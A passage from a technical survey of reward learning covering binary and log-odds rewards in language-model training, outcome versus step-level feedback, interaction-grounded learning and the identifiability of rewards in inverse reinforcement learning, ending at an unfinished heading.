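All three rewards put the first three outcomes in the same order, but the gaps between outcomes differ. Suppose one action always leads to the 0.9 outcome and another leads to the 0.5 or the 0.9999 outcome with equal probability. The first action has the higher average probability (0.9 against 0.75) and log-probability, but the second has the higher average log-odds (4.6 against 2.2).

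If success is the goal, the first action is better, because it succeeds 90% of the time and the second 75%. The log-odds are the right reward if the label is a noisy report about something else. For example, users may click thumbs up more often for better replies, with probabilities that follow the logistic curve. The designer then cares about the quality of the reply, and the 0.9999 outcome is much better than the 0.9 one. Both readings predict the same labels, so more labels can't show which is right.

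Log-probability suits a chain of independent stages that must all succeed, because the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. It penalises near-certain failure heavily. For example, an outcome that succeeds with probability 0.3 has a log-probability of −1.2. A gamble with equal chances of a success probability of 0.01 or 0.8 succeeds more often, about 40% of the time, but its average log-probability is lower, at −2.4. An outcome that never succeeds has a log-probability of minus infinity. Log-odds are infinite at success probabilities of both 0 and 1, so an outcome that never fails causes the same problem as a unanimous comparison.

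Researchers studying tasks with several steps have chosen different quantities to maximise. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, assume that the probability of a positive label is the sigmoid of the total reward, and they look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. They contrast this with earlier work by Chatterji and colleagues, which maximises the probability of a positive label.

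Maximising the probability of a positive label can make the best action depend on earlier rewards, even when the current state is the same. Suppose the last step is a choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 4 and −3. The certain reward has the higher expected value, 1 against 0.5. But the gamble raises the chance of a positive label from 5% to 25% if the earlier rewards total −4, and lowers it from 99% to 87% if they total 4.

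### When every correct reply gets the same label

A program that checks answers usually labels the same reply the same way every time. Each reply's success probability is then 0 or 1, so the labels divide replies into two groups but don't rank them within either group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for a correct answer and another for correct reasoning, with a reward that depends only on the first. A reply that reaches the correct answer because two mistakes cancel therefore gets the same reward as a sound proof.

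*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, in training with binary rewards, every policy that produces only correct replies has the highest possible expected reward, whether it always gives the same reply or many different ones. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model breaks the tie. As the penalty's strength β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the starting model conditioned on success.

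In a toy example, five replies have starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. The limiting policy gives the correct replies probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The second reply is now the most likely, but only because the starting model already gave it a higher probability than the other correct replies. Its higher probability in the trained policy is therefore not evidence that it is the best reply.

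The size of the reward for success is also a convention, because only its ratio to β affects the best policy. By the earlier formula for training with this penalty, the best policy's log-odds of success are the starting model's log-odds plus 1/β. A model that starts with a 50% success rate reaches 73% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.2. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate instead of β, since the rate is easier to interpret.

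Real networks can't represent every policy, and Dymetman argues that, under this limit, a small β favours policies that repeat a few correct replies. In the toy example, one candidate policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right mix of correct replies. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the third reply 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the training objective.

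### Expected success or maximum likelihood

A language model usually trains on many questions, and its current probability p of answering correctly varies from question to question. The choice of reward determines how much improvement on one question counts relative to improvement on another. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that popular training algorithms make this choice implicitly. Each algorithm increases the average of some function h(p) over the questions, so the slope h′(p) is the weight on a small improvement in p.

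| Training method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct replies | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, dividing by the variance | log-odds | 101 | 4 | 101 |

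The last three rows describe the limit of many attempts per question. Suppose a small model can reach a success probability of 0.9 on each of two questions, or 0.5 on one and 0.9999 on the other. The first three objectives are higher for 0.9 on both, but the log-odds objective is higher for the uneven result, as in the choice between the two actions. If there is only one question, or if the model can learn to answer every question perfectly, all four objectives have the same best policies. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain probability.

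Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for log p. Here "likelihood" means the model's own chance of success, whereas the reward-fitting methods described earlier maximise the likelihood of the observed labels. The argument starts from the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

(1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term (k = 1), which amounts to maximising p. MaxRL keeps as many terms as the model makes attempts at each question. REINFORCE adds up the updates from the successful attempts and divides by the number of attempts, and MaxRL only changes the divisor to the number of successes. For a question with p = 0.01, the weight rises from 1 under REINFORCE to 15 under MaxRL with 16 attempts and 72 with 128.

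MaxRL was first tested on image classification, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible. The reward was 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE made little progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while MaxRL with enough guesses closely matched exact training. On mathematical reasoning, MaxRL was reported to be up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO when the trained model makes many attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one.

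These results are good evidence that weighting by 1/p helps a model learn from rare successes, but they don't establish that the log-probability of success on a question measures its value to anyone. Davis and Recht also object that the logarithm has a natural maximum-likelihood interpretation only if a question has a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues treat all equivalent outputs as one answer, which suits numerical problems better than essays. A developer can reasonably train with log p and still judge the finished model by how often it succeeds.

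### What a label on a whole attempt reveals about its steps

Suppose a robot approaches a cup from the left or the right and then grips it firmly or lightly. The true step rewards are 2 for left, 0 for right, 1 for firm and −1 for light, and the success probability is the sigmoid of the summed rewards for the two steps taken.

| Attempt | Total reward | Success probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, firm | 3 | 0.953 |
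| Left, light | 1 | 0.731 |
| Right, firm | 1 | 0.731 |
| Right, light | −1 | 0.269 |

Because the threshold is fixed, the log-odds give all four totals without the unknown constant that comparisons leave. The totals show that left is better than right, and firm better than light, by 2 each. As with comparisons of whole trajectories, they don't determine how the reward is divided between the steps, since adding 5 to both approaches and subtracting 5 from both grips changes no total. In general, the labels determine a combination of step rewards only if it can be formed by adding and subtracting multiples of the observed totals. If the robot always combined left with firm and right with light, the learner would know only the totals 3 and −1, and the difference of 4 could come entirely from the approach or entirely from the grip.

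Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examine how much this ambiguity harms the choice of a policy in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* In their main setting, the learner observes the total reward of each attempt, which is more information than a success label provides. It then fits step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible. The danger is that errors of +5 on one step and −5 on another could cancel in the data but not under a new policy that combines the steps differently.

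They prove that this danger is limited if the data come from a policy that looks only at the current state and if the data cover the state-action pairs that the new policy uses. Under such a policy, when many attempts reach the same state by different routes, what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the route. If the errors before that state differed from route to route, the later errors could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. The earlier errors must therefore add up to nearly the same number on every route, and the later errors to nearly its opposite. This constant shift is harmless when a new policy recombines the routes. The argument doesn't apply to a robot that always acts firmly after approaching from the left and lightly after approaching from the right, because its action depends on how it reached the state.

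For attempts with H steps, the error in a new policy's estimated return is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of attempts and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take any given action in any given state. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, the choices don't affect which states follow, and the new policy always makes the same choice. Then C is 2. The corresponding ratio for whole attempts, which earlier bounds used, is 2²⁰, or about a million.

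This advantage disappears in the standard description of a language model, where the state is the whole text so far. Different routes never lead to the same state, so C is essentially as large as the ratio for whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. When they replace totals with Bradley-Terry comparisons of attempts, the bound also gains a factor of V e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total.

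A learner that collects its own attempts also has to decide what to try next. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a reward first and then exploring as if it were correct can fail, because the learner may get stuck in a region where it learns nothing new from its attempts. It can then need infinitely many attempts. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the estimates of future return together, favoring combinations that predict a high return. The algorithm's guarantee covers success labels if the step rewards add up to the success probability.

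They also construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on d unknown weights and the learner already knows the transitions. If the learner observes the reward of each step, existing algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² attempts to find a policy within ε of the best. If it observes only the outcome of the whole attempt, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d. The more optimistic results therefore require good coverage of the relevant states and actions.

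### Step rewards from further attempts

If the learner can restart from any point in an attempt, it can estimate each step's effect directly. It takes a step, has a helper policy finish the attempt many times, and records how often the helper succeeds. This success rate estimates the helper's Q value for the step. Subtracting the helper's average success rate when starting just before the step gives the step's advantage.

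The difference matters when a training algorithm adds up the step rewards. Suppose a chatbot can ask a clarifying question or skip it, and then has two possible replies. If it asks, one reply always succeeds and the other always fails. If it skips the question, both replies succeed 80% of the time. The helper chooses at random at every step, so it succeeds 50% of the time after asking, 80% after skipping and 65% overall.

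| Plan | True success rate | Sum of Q values | Sum of advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask, then give the good reply | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Ask, then give the bad reply | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.15 − 0.5 = −0.65 |
| Skip, then give either reply | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

Adding up the Q values wrongly ranks skipping the question above asking it, because the sum counts the chance of success at every step. The advantages add up to the true success rate minus 0.65 for every plan, so they rank asking higher. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any helper policy as rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward, and that using Q values can lead to a worse one.

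The advantages still don't determine a unique reward for each step. With a helper that always acts optimally, asking and then giving the good reply each have an advantage of 0, and skipping has an advantage of −0.2. The good reply's advantage drops from 0.5 to 0 although the task is the same. This is potential-based shaping again, with the helper's expected success as the potential.

An earlier experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on labels for each step of a mathematical solution did better than those trained on one label for the whole solution. A large reward model supplied both kinds of label, and a third set came from checking the final answer. The researchers trained smaller reward models on each set and used them to choose the best of 500 solutions. Step labels kept their advantage at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.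 Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked better than answer checks, which approve wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

This is consistent with the theory of Jia and colleagues, which leaves out factors that grow with the number of steps and guarantees little when every partial solution is a different state. Checking the answer also doesn't measure whether the solution is sound, and no method of dividing up the reward can correct that.

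### Labels on segments

A cheaper compromise is to divide an attempt into a few segments and label each one. Du and colleagues study attempts of H steps in m equal segments, where each label is positive with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the segment's total reward. They measure regret, the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. If step rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

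exp(H r_max / 2m),

and their lower bound contains nearly the same exponential, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. The cause is again the flat part of the sigmoid, which a long segment's total can easily reach.

The table shows this factor for 20 steps with rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. The lower bound also grows with √m, which the last column includes.

| Segments | Largest total in a segment | Exponential factor | Factor × √m |
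| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts. These figures are for the worst case, and a long segment still produces informative labels if its total is near zero.

If the labeller reports the segment's total reward with some noise, the number of segments hardly matters, because the reported total doesn't flatten out as the true total grows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend both results to large state spaces in which rewards are weighted sums of known features. They also let the learner choose segments of different lengths and find that equal lengths give the best bound, because lengthening one segment worsens the bound more than shortening another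 improves it. In the example, the relevant sum of the reciprocals of the sigmoid's slopes is about 300 for two segments of 10 steps and 1,800 for segments of 15 and 5.

A labeller could instead give the whole attempt a grade. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, model scores from 0 to K − 1 and define the reward as the expected score. With only two grades, this is the success probability. More grades carry more information, but the uncertainty in the paper's guarantee still grows exponentially with the largest allowed size of the model's weights. Their experiments used a much narrower range of uncertainty, so the successful results don't test the guarantee.

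### When the success signal is hidden

Sometimes the learner doesn't receive a clear success label. A smart speaker may record a user singing along, sighing or falling silent after a song, with no label showing which reaction means approval. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) formalises this problem. In each round, the learner observes a context x, takes one of K actions and receives feedback y. The feedback reflects a reward of 0 or 1 that the learner never observes. The learner has to find a policy π and a reward decoder ψ, which assigns each possible value of y a number between 0 and 1.

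Choosing the pair with the highest decoded reward fails immediately, because a decoder that calls every reaction a success gives every policy a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise the improvement over a policy that they know to be bad, such as choosing at random. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, the improvement equals

(V(π) − V(bad)) × Δψ.

V is a policy's true success rate. Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure.

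This product is positive when its factors are both positive or both negative. Suppose there are ten songs and exactly one suits each request, so a random choice succeeds 10% of the time. The best policy with the correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The worst policy with the reversed decoder, which treats annoyance as approval, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the correct pair scores higher. With two songs, a random choice succeeds half the time and both pairs score 0.5, so no amount of feedback could show whether the user is pleased or annoyed.

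The assumption that random actions fail more often than they succeed breaks the tie. The product formula also needs the other assumption, that feedback depends only on the reward. If users hum whatever song is playing, a decoder could treat humming song 3 as success. A policy that always plays song 3 would then have a decoded success rate of 1, compared with 0.1 for random choice. Its score would be 0.9, the same as the correct solution's.

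### Inferring success from which action caused the feedback

People also express the same opinion in different ways. One user may sing along when pleased, while another may fall silent. In *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore let the feedback depend on both the hidden reward and the context, which can include the user's identity. They build on inverse kinematics, a method by Maghakian and colleagues in which the learner acts at random and trains a model to guess the action from the context and the feedback.

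Let f(a) be the success probability of action a in a given context, and F the sum of these probabilities over all K actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action was a is

- f(a)/F after a success;
- (1 − f(a))/(K − F) after a failure.

With ten songs and one suitable choice, the learner can identify the song with certainty from a pleased reaction, while an annoyed reaction leaves nine songs, each with a probability of 11%. The learner can therefore infer success when the feedback makes the chosen action easy to guess. With two songs, both reactions identify the song with certainty, so the learner again cannot tell which one means success. The method requires that F be below K/2 and that some action in each context succeed often enough to stand out.

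Zhang and colleagues use a rule that moves gradually from failure to success as the guessed probability rises. With a hard threshold, a tiny estimation error near the threshold could flip the result. They prove that if the guessed probabilities are correct, the decoded reward is exact for the best action and never too high for the others.

The recovered reward can be much too low for choices other than the best one. Suppose one song succeeds 90% of the time, a second 30% and the other eight never. Given a success, the probability that it came from the first song is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, and the probability that it came from the second is 0.25. With the threshold set at 0.75, the ramp starts at 0.43, so the decoder counts every success of the second song as a failure. The learner recovers the best choice, but not how the second song compares with the eight that never succeed.

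*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end. The learner first identifies which final states it can reach reliably, because it needs to visit each one many times. It then acts at random in those states, learns to predict the final action from the feedback and builds a separate decoder for each state.

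In some final states, such as a conversation that can no longer succeed, every action has the same success probability c. The feedback there carries no information about the action, so inverse kinematics can't distinguish a state where every action fails from one where every action succeeds, and the learner can't tell whether to seek the state or avoid it. The designer therefore has to supply c, for example by setting it to 0 for conversations that end in "I don't know".

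The guarantees are also weaker for the multi-step extension. The bound on total regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3) for the single-step method and as T^(3/4) for the extension. By these bounds, reducing the average regret per round tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds with the single-step method and 10,000 times as many with the extension.

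## Recovering rewards from the behaviour of nearly deterministic experts

In demonstrations, the answers are an expert's choices of action. It is harder to recover rewards from these choices than from comparisons of finished outcomes, because an expert chooses an action partly for what it makes possible later. The learner therefore has to separate immediate rewards from expected future ones, which is harder still if the expert makes the same choice nearly every time.

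### Three models of the expert

Let V(s) be the value of state s, meaning the expected return from there on. The value of taking action a in that state is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The usual models of an expert differ in how the expert chooses an action and in what V includes. In the table, λ is the temperature.

| Model of the expert | How the expert chooses | What a perfectly known policy determines |
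| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | Which actions are best in each state |
| Noisily rational | With probabilities proportional to e^(Q/λ), where V assumes perfect choices from then on | The gaps in Q within each state, if the learner knows λ |
| Entropy-regularised | With probabilities proportional to e^(Q/λ), where V includes a bonus for future randomness | The gaps in this version of Q within each state, if the learner knows λ |

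Ng and Russell gave an early machine-learning treatment of the optimal model in 2000, as Cao and colleagues recount. They described all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then used linear programming to pick the one that separates this policy most clearly from the alternatives. Such a rule gives a single answer, but the size of the rewards depends on the limits the learner places on them. If every reward in the drinks task must lie between −10 and 10, making the expert's lead as large as possible gives 10 to walking and to fetching the glass, and −10 to the plastic cup and to breaking the glass. The true rewards, in the same order, are 0, 10, 6 and 0.

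An entropy-regularised expert maximises the return plus λ times the entropy of the choice at each step. The value of a state then becomes

V(s) = λ log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ),

with the sum over all actions. This is higher than the best Q value, especially if there are several good options. Suppose the cupboard holds 20 equally good glasses, each with a reward of 10, and λ = 1. A noisily rational expert values being at the cupboard at 10 and an entropy-regularised one at 10 + log 20, or about 13. With a discount rate of 0.9, the first expert walks to the cupboard 95.3% of the time and the second 99.7%. A learner who applied the noisily rational model to the second expert would estimate the plastic cup's reward as 3.3 instead of 6.

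### All the rewards that fit one policy

For an entropy-regularised expert, the probability of an action is π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner can estimate π by counting actions, but never observes V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function of the state. To see why, pick an arbitrary function v, put it in place of V in the formula, and compute the values that the resulting reward implies:

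λ log Σ e^((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) e^(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and that equation has only one solution. An expert with this reward therefore has v as its value function and π as its policy. The v terms are potential-based shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to 1. The remaining 100 degrees of freedom are the values of v, one per state.

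In the drinks task with λ = 1, the expert walks to the cupboard 95.3% of the time and, once there, fetches the glass 99.995% of the time. The table shows three rewards that produce exactly this behaviour. The end of the task has a value of 0 in each.

| v at the start | v at the cupboard | Plastic cup | Walk | Fetch the glass | Break the glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.05 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
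| 0 | 0 | −3.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | 10 | −3.05 | −9.05 | 10 | 0 |

Setting v to 0 makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect make this kind of choice, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted expert.

A learner with the noisily rational model has the same freedom. Repeating the derivation with V(s) as the highest Q value gives

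r(s, a) = λ log(π(a|s) / π_max(s)) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where π_max(s) is the probability of the expert's favourite action. If the expert almost always takes that action, π_max is close to 1 and the two formulas nearly agree. With 20 equal glasses it is about 1/20, which is why the two models disagreed about the plastic cup. For nearly deterministic experts, the choice between these two models therefore matters less than the difficulty of estimating the small probabilities.

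### Using a second discount rate or environment

The freedom in v exists because one policy mixes immediate rewards with future ones. A second expert with the same rewards but a different discount rate mixes them differently. Suppose one expert in the drinks task has a discount rate of 0.9 and another 0.5, both at λ = 1. The log-odds of walking over handing out the cup are 3 for the patient expert and −1 for the impatient one. Write g for the reward of fetching the glass, w for walking and c for the cup. Both experts nearly always fetch the glass once they reach the cupboard, so the value there is almost exactly g, and

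w + 0.9g − c = 3,
w + 0.5g − c = −1.

Subtracting gives 0.4g = 4, so g = 10 and w − c = −6. The learner has found the reward of the glass without seeing one broken. It still cannot recover the reward of breaking a glass, because an expert at λ = 1 breaks one only once in about 22,000 visits.

The level of w and c together also stays unknown, because no action leads back to the start. Cao and colleagues prove that two experts identify the whole reward up to a constant if their environments or discount rates differ enough, a condition they call value-distinguishing. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. Setting the two experts' formulas for the reward equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknown values per state.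 The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant stays undetermined.

If only the discount rate differs, the test is simpler. The learner lists, for each state, how the next-state probabilities differ between actions, and these differences must have rank |S| − 1. The drinks task has three states, including the end, so it needs two independent differences, and it fails because it has only one. The plastic cup leads to the end and walking leads to the cupboard, which gives one difference, but both actions at the cupboard lead to the end. If the robot returned to the start after each drink, there would be two states and one difference would be enough. Rolland and colleagues note that the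 same condition lets a single expert identify a reward that doesn't depend on the action, if such a reward exists.

In the experiments, 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions all passed the general test. So did a pair of 100-cell grids in which the robot's moves were random to different degrees.

In some environments, the learner can't recover the reward function however many experts it observes. Suppose the state includes the wind, which no action affects. Adding 100 to every reward on windy days changes no decision, so no expert's behaviour can reveal the change. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control demand or the weather.

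A learner may be able to predict behaviour in a new environment even when it cannot identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a particular new environment. On a windy grid with 400 states, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns, although the reward was not identifiable. Restricting the form of the reward can help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the general test gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could identify it exactly from two experts.

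Both rank tests depend only on the transitions and discount rates (and the features, if any). They assume the policies are known exactly, so a set of experts can pass them even if the experts' rare actions never appear in the data.

An expert who always acts optimally provides no log-odds to put into the equations. The patient expert walks and the impatient one hands over the cup. If walking earns 0, we can infer only that the cup is worth between 0.5 and 0.9 times as much as the glass. Observing experts with discount rates between theirs would narrow the range, and finding the switch at 0.6 would give the exact ratio. Changing the discount rate thus reveals relative values in the same way as changing the odds of a gamble. For the general case, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Singh and others showing that a learner that observes a demonstrator in several well-chosen environments can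 identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a positive scale.

### Deadlines and deterministic transitions

When a task has a deadline, one expert's behaviour can provide the variation that would otherwise require a second expert. The expert's choices on the last step depend only on the immediate reward and the final reward for where the task ends, so a learner who knows the final rewards can infer differences in immediate reward from those choices. Earlier choices also depend on later rewards. If the reward of each action stays the same throughout, the change in the expert's policy over time helps to separate the effects of immediate and later rewards.

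Kim and co-authors analysed this case in 2021 for entropy-regularised experts in environments with deterministic transitions. Cao and colleagues generalise the result and list conditions under which the reward is identifiable up to a constant. In one version, the expert can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, and a deadline of at least d + 1 steps is enough. In another, the expert can return to the starting state by two loops whose lengths have no common factor, and a deadline of at least d plus the product of the lengths is enough. With loops of 2 and 3 steps and d = 4, that is 10 steps.

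These conditions rule out environments that force the agent to visit groups of states in a fixed cycle. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square on every step, so it always alternates between black and white. With a discount rate of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward on black squares and subtracting 1/0.9 on white ones changes the total discounted reward of every route from a given square by the same amount, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. Letting the robot wait on its starting square breaks the alternation. From a corner of the board, the farthest square is 14 moves away, so a deadline of 15 steps is enough.

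The theorem needs random choices as well as deterministic transitions. It also assumes that the learner knows the policy at every time step, and estimating that policy takes many runs.

### What happens as the temperature falls

Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with a difference in value of 1. At a temperature of 1, the expert takes the worse action with probability 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.000045. The last column of the table gives the number of demonstrations needed to measure this difference with a standard error of 0.1, if the learner knows the temperature.

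| Temperature | Probability of the worse action | Chance that 1,000 demonstrations contain none | Demonstrations needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | practically 0 | 509 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | practically 0 | 238 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.1% | 602 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 96% | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | over 99.9% | 121 million |

Some consistency in the expert's choices helps, because a given error in the log-odds produces a smaller error in the reward gap when the temperature λ is small. The best temperature here is about 0.4, where the gap is 2.4 times the temperature, the same ratio as for the links in a chain of comparisons. Below 0.2, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially as the temperature falls.

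The theorem of Cao and colleagues does not address this problem, because it assumes the learner knows the exact policy. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × log 0.000045 = −1 for the worse action and almost 0 for the better one, so the gap between them is correct.

In real data, an action that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to every count. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) does this to find a starting point for its algorithm. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 demonstrations, none of which show the worse action, the estimated gap is 0.69 for ε = 1, 0.92 for ε = 0.1 and 1.15 for ε = 0.01. The learner's settings therefore determine the estimate, as they do with unanimous comparisons.

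In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove, for finite samples, how fast the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. They estimate the policy by minimising the log-loss, which again splits into a divergence and a conditional entropy. They then select the compatible reward function with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. For an expert who repeatedly faces the two actions above at λ = 1, the selected rewards are 0.27 and −0.73. This gives the learner a definite target, but true rewards of 10 and 9 would lead to the same target.

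Their bound on the squared error is proportional to λ², which seems to favour experts with low temperatures. But the bound also requires a minimum probability α for every action, and it grows with log(1/α). If the Q values in a state differ by at most Γ, the minimum that they derive for |A| actions is

1 / (1 + (|A| − 1)e^(Γ/λ)).

For two actions and Γ = 1, it falls from 0.27 to 0.000045 as the temperature drops from 1 to 0.1.

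The bound also weights errors by the expert's visiting frequencies, so errors about actions the expert almost never takes hardly count. For example, at λ = 0.1, an estimated gap of 0.69 is 31% too small, but its weighted squared error is only about 4 in a million. This is acceptable for imitating the expert, but not for choosing between the worse action and another option when the better action is unavailable.

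### Separating reward scale from temperature

The calculations so far assume that the learner knows the temperature λ. If it doesn't, the reward's scale is unknown too, as with comparisons. Zhu and colleagues state that multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. This holds in every environment and for every discount rate, so observing the expert in other environments doesn't help determine the scale if the temperature is unknown there too.

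A reward in known units would let the learner separate the better action's advantage, g, from the temperature, λ. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the better action are 2, and fall to 1 when that action costs an extra €1. If money counts in the reward at a known rate of 1 per euro, then g/λ = 2 and (g − 1)/λ = 1, which give λ = 1 and g = 2. Without a reward in known units, the learner has to fix the scale by convention. Zhu and colleagues centre the rewards in each state so that they average to zero, which removes the shaping, and rescale them to a standard overall size. The temperature is then identifiable only relative to that size, so an animal that cares twice as much about its destination gets the same estimates as one that chooses half as randomly.

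They use this convention to study groups whose members differ in both goals and consistency. Their model has K rewards and H temperatures, and each trajectory comes from one combination that the learner doesn't observe. They prove that if every state is reachable from every other, long enough trajectories determine all the rewards, the temperatures and the share of each combination. With |S| states, 2KH|S| − 1 steps are enough, which is 639 steps on a grid of 80 cells with two rewards and two temperatures. In simulations with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, a standard model-selection criterion picked the right numbers of rewards and temperatures in at least 90% of runs.

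Zhu and colleagues also prove that a mixture with KH rewards and a single temperature can't reproduce such data. The proof depends on the convention that rewards don't differ in overall size. Without that convention, a single temperature with larger and smaller copies of each reward would fit the data perfectly. The proof therefore can't show that two animals differ in randomness rather than in how much they care about the rewards.

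The method selected four rewards and three temperatures for 140 migration records from 79 white storks. Younger birds more often belonged to a group that migrated southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Birds assigned higher temperatures changed direction more and tended to be farther ahead along the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the apparent randomness of the birds in front may be a search for rising air that the others then use.

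### Randomness as missing information

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Economists usually explain random-looking choices by assuming that people always choose optimally but know things that the observer doesn't. If these hidden factors add independent errors with an extreme value distribution to the value of each action, the choice probabilities have the same form as those of an entropy-regularised expert.

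The temperature then measures how much information the observer lacks. Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads on 27% of days because it passes a shop. At λ = 1, the logistic formula gives the faster road an average reward 1 higher than the slower road's. A learner that also recorded the driver's shopping list could predict every trip, so the answers would become deterministic. Treating the slower trips as mistakes would lead to worse decisions. Relative to always taking the slower road, a car that always took the faster road would get an average reward of 1, while the driver gets 1.31 by taking the slower road when it helps.

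The two fields also use the recovered rewards differently. Economists want to predict responses to changes that have no close precedent. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues studied Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little. Past data couldn't show directly what a lower tax would do, so the researchers estimated people's preferences and used them to calculate what people would choose under other tax rates. This calculation requires knowing how much people value a car relative to money.

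In machine learning, the aim is more often to train a program. Google Maps learned a reward for routes from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16% to 24%, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application. Better recommendations mainly show that the reward ranks routes well.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

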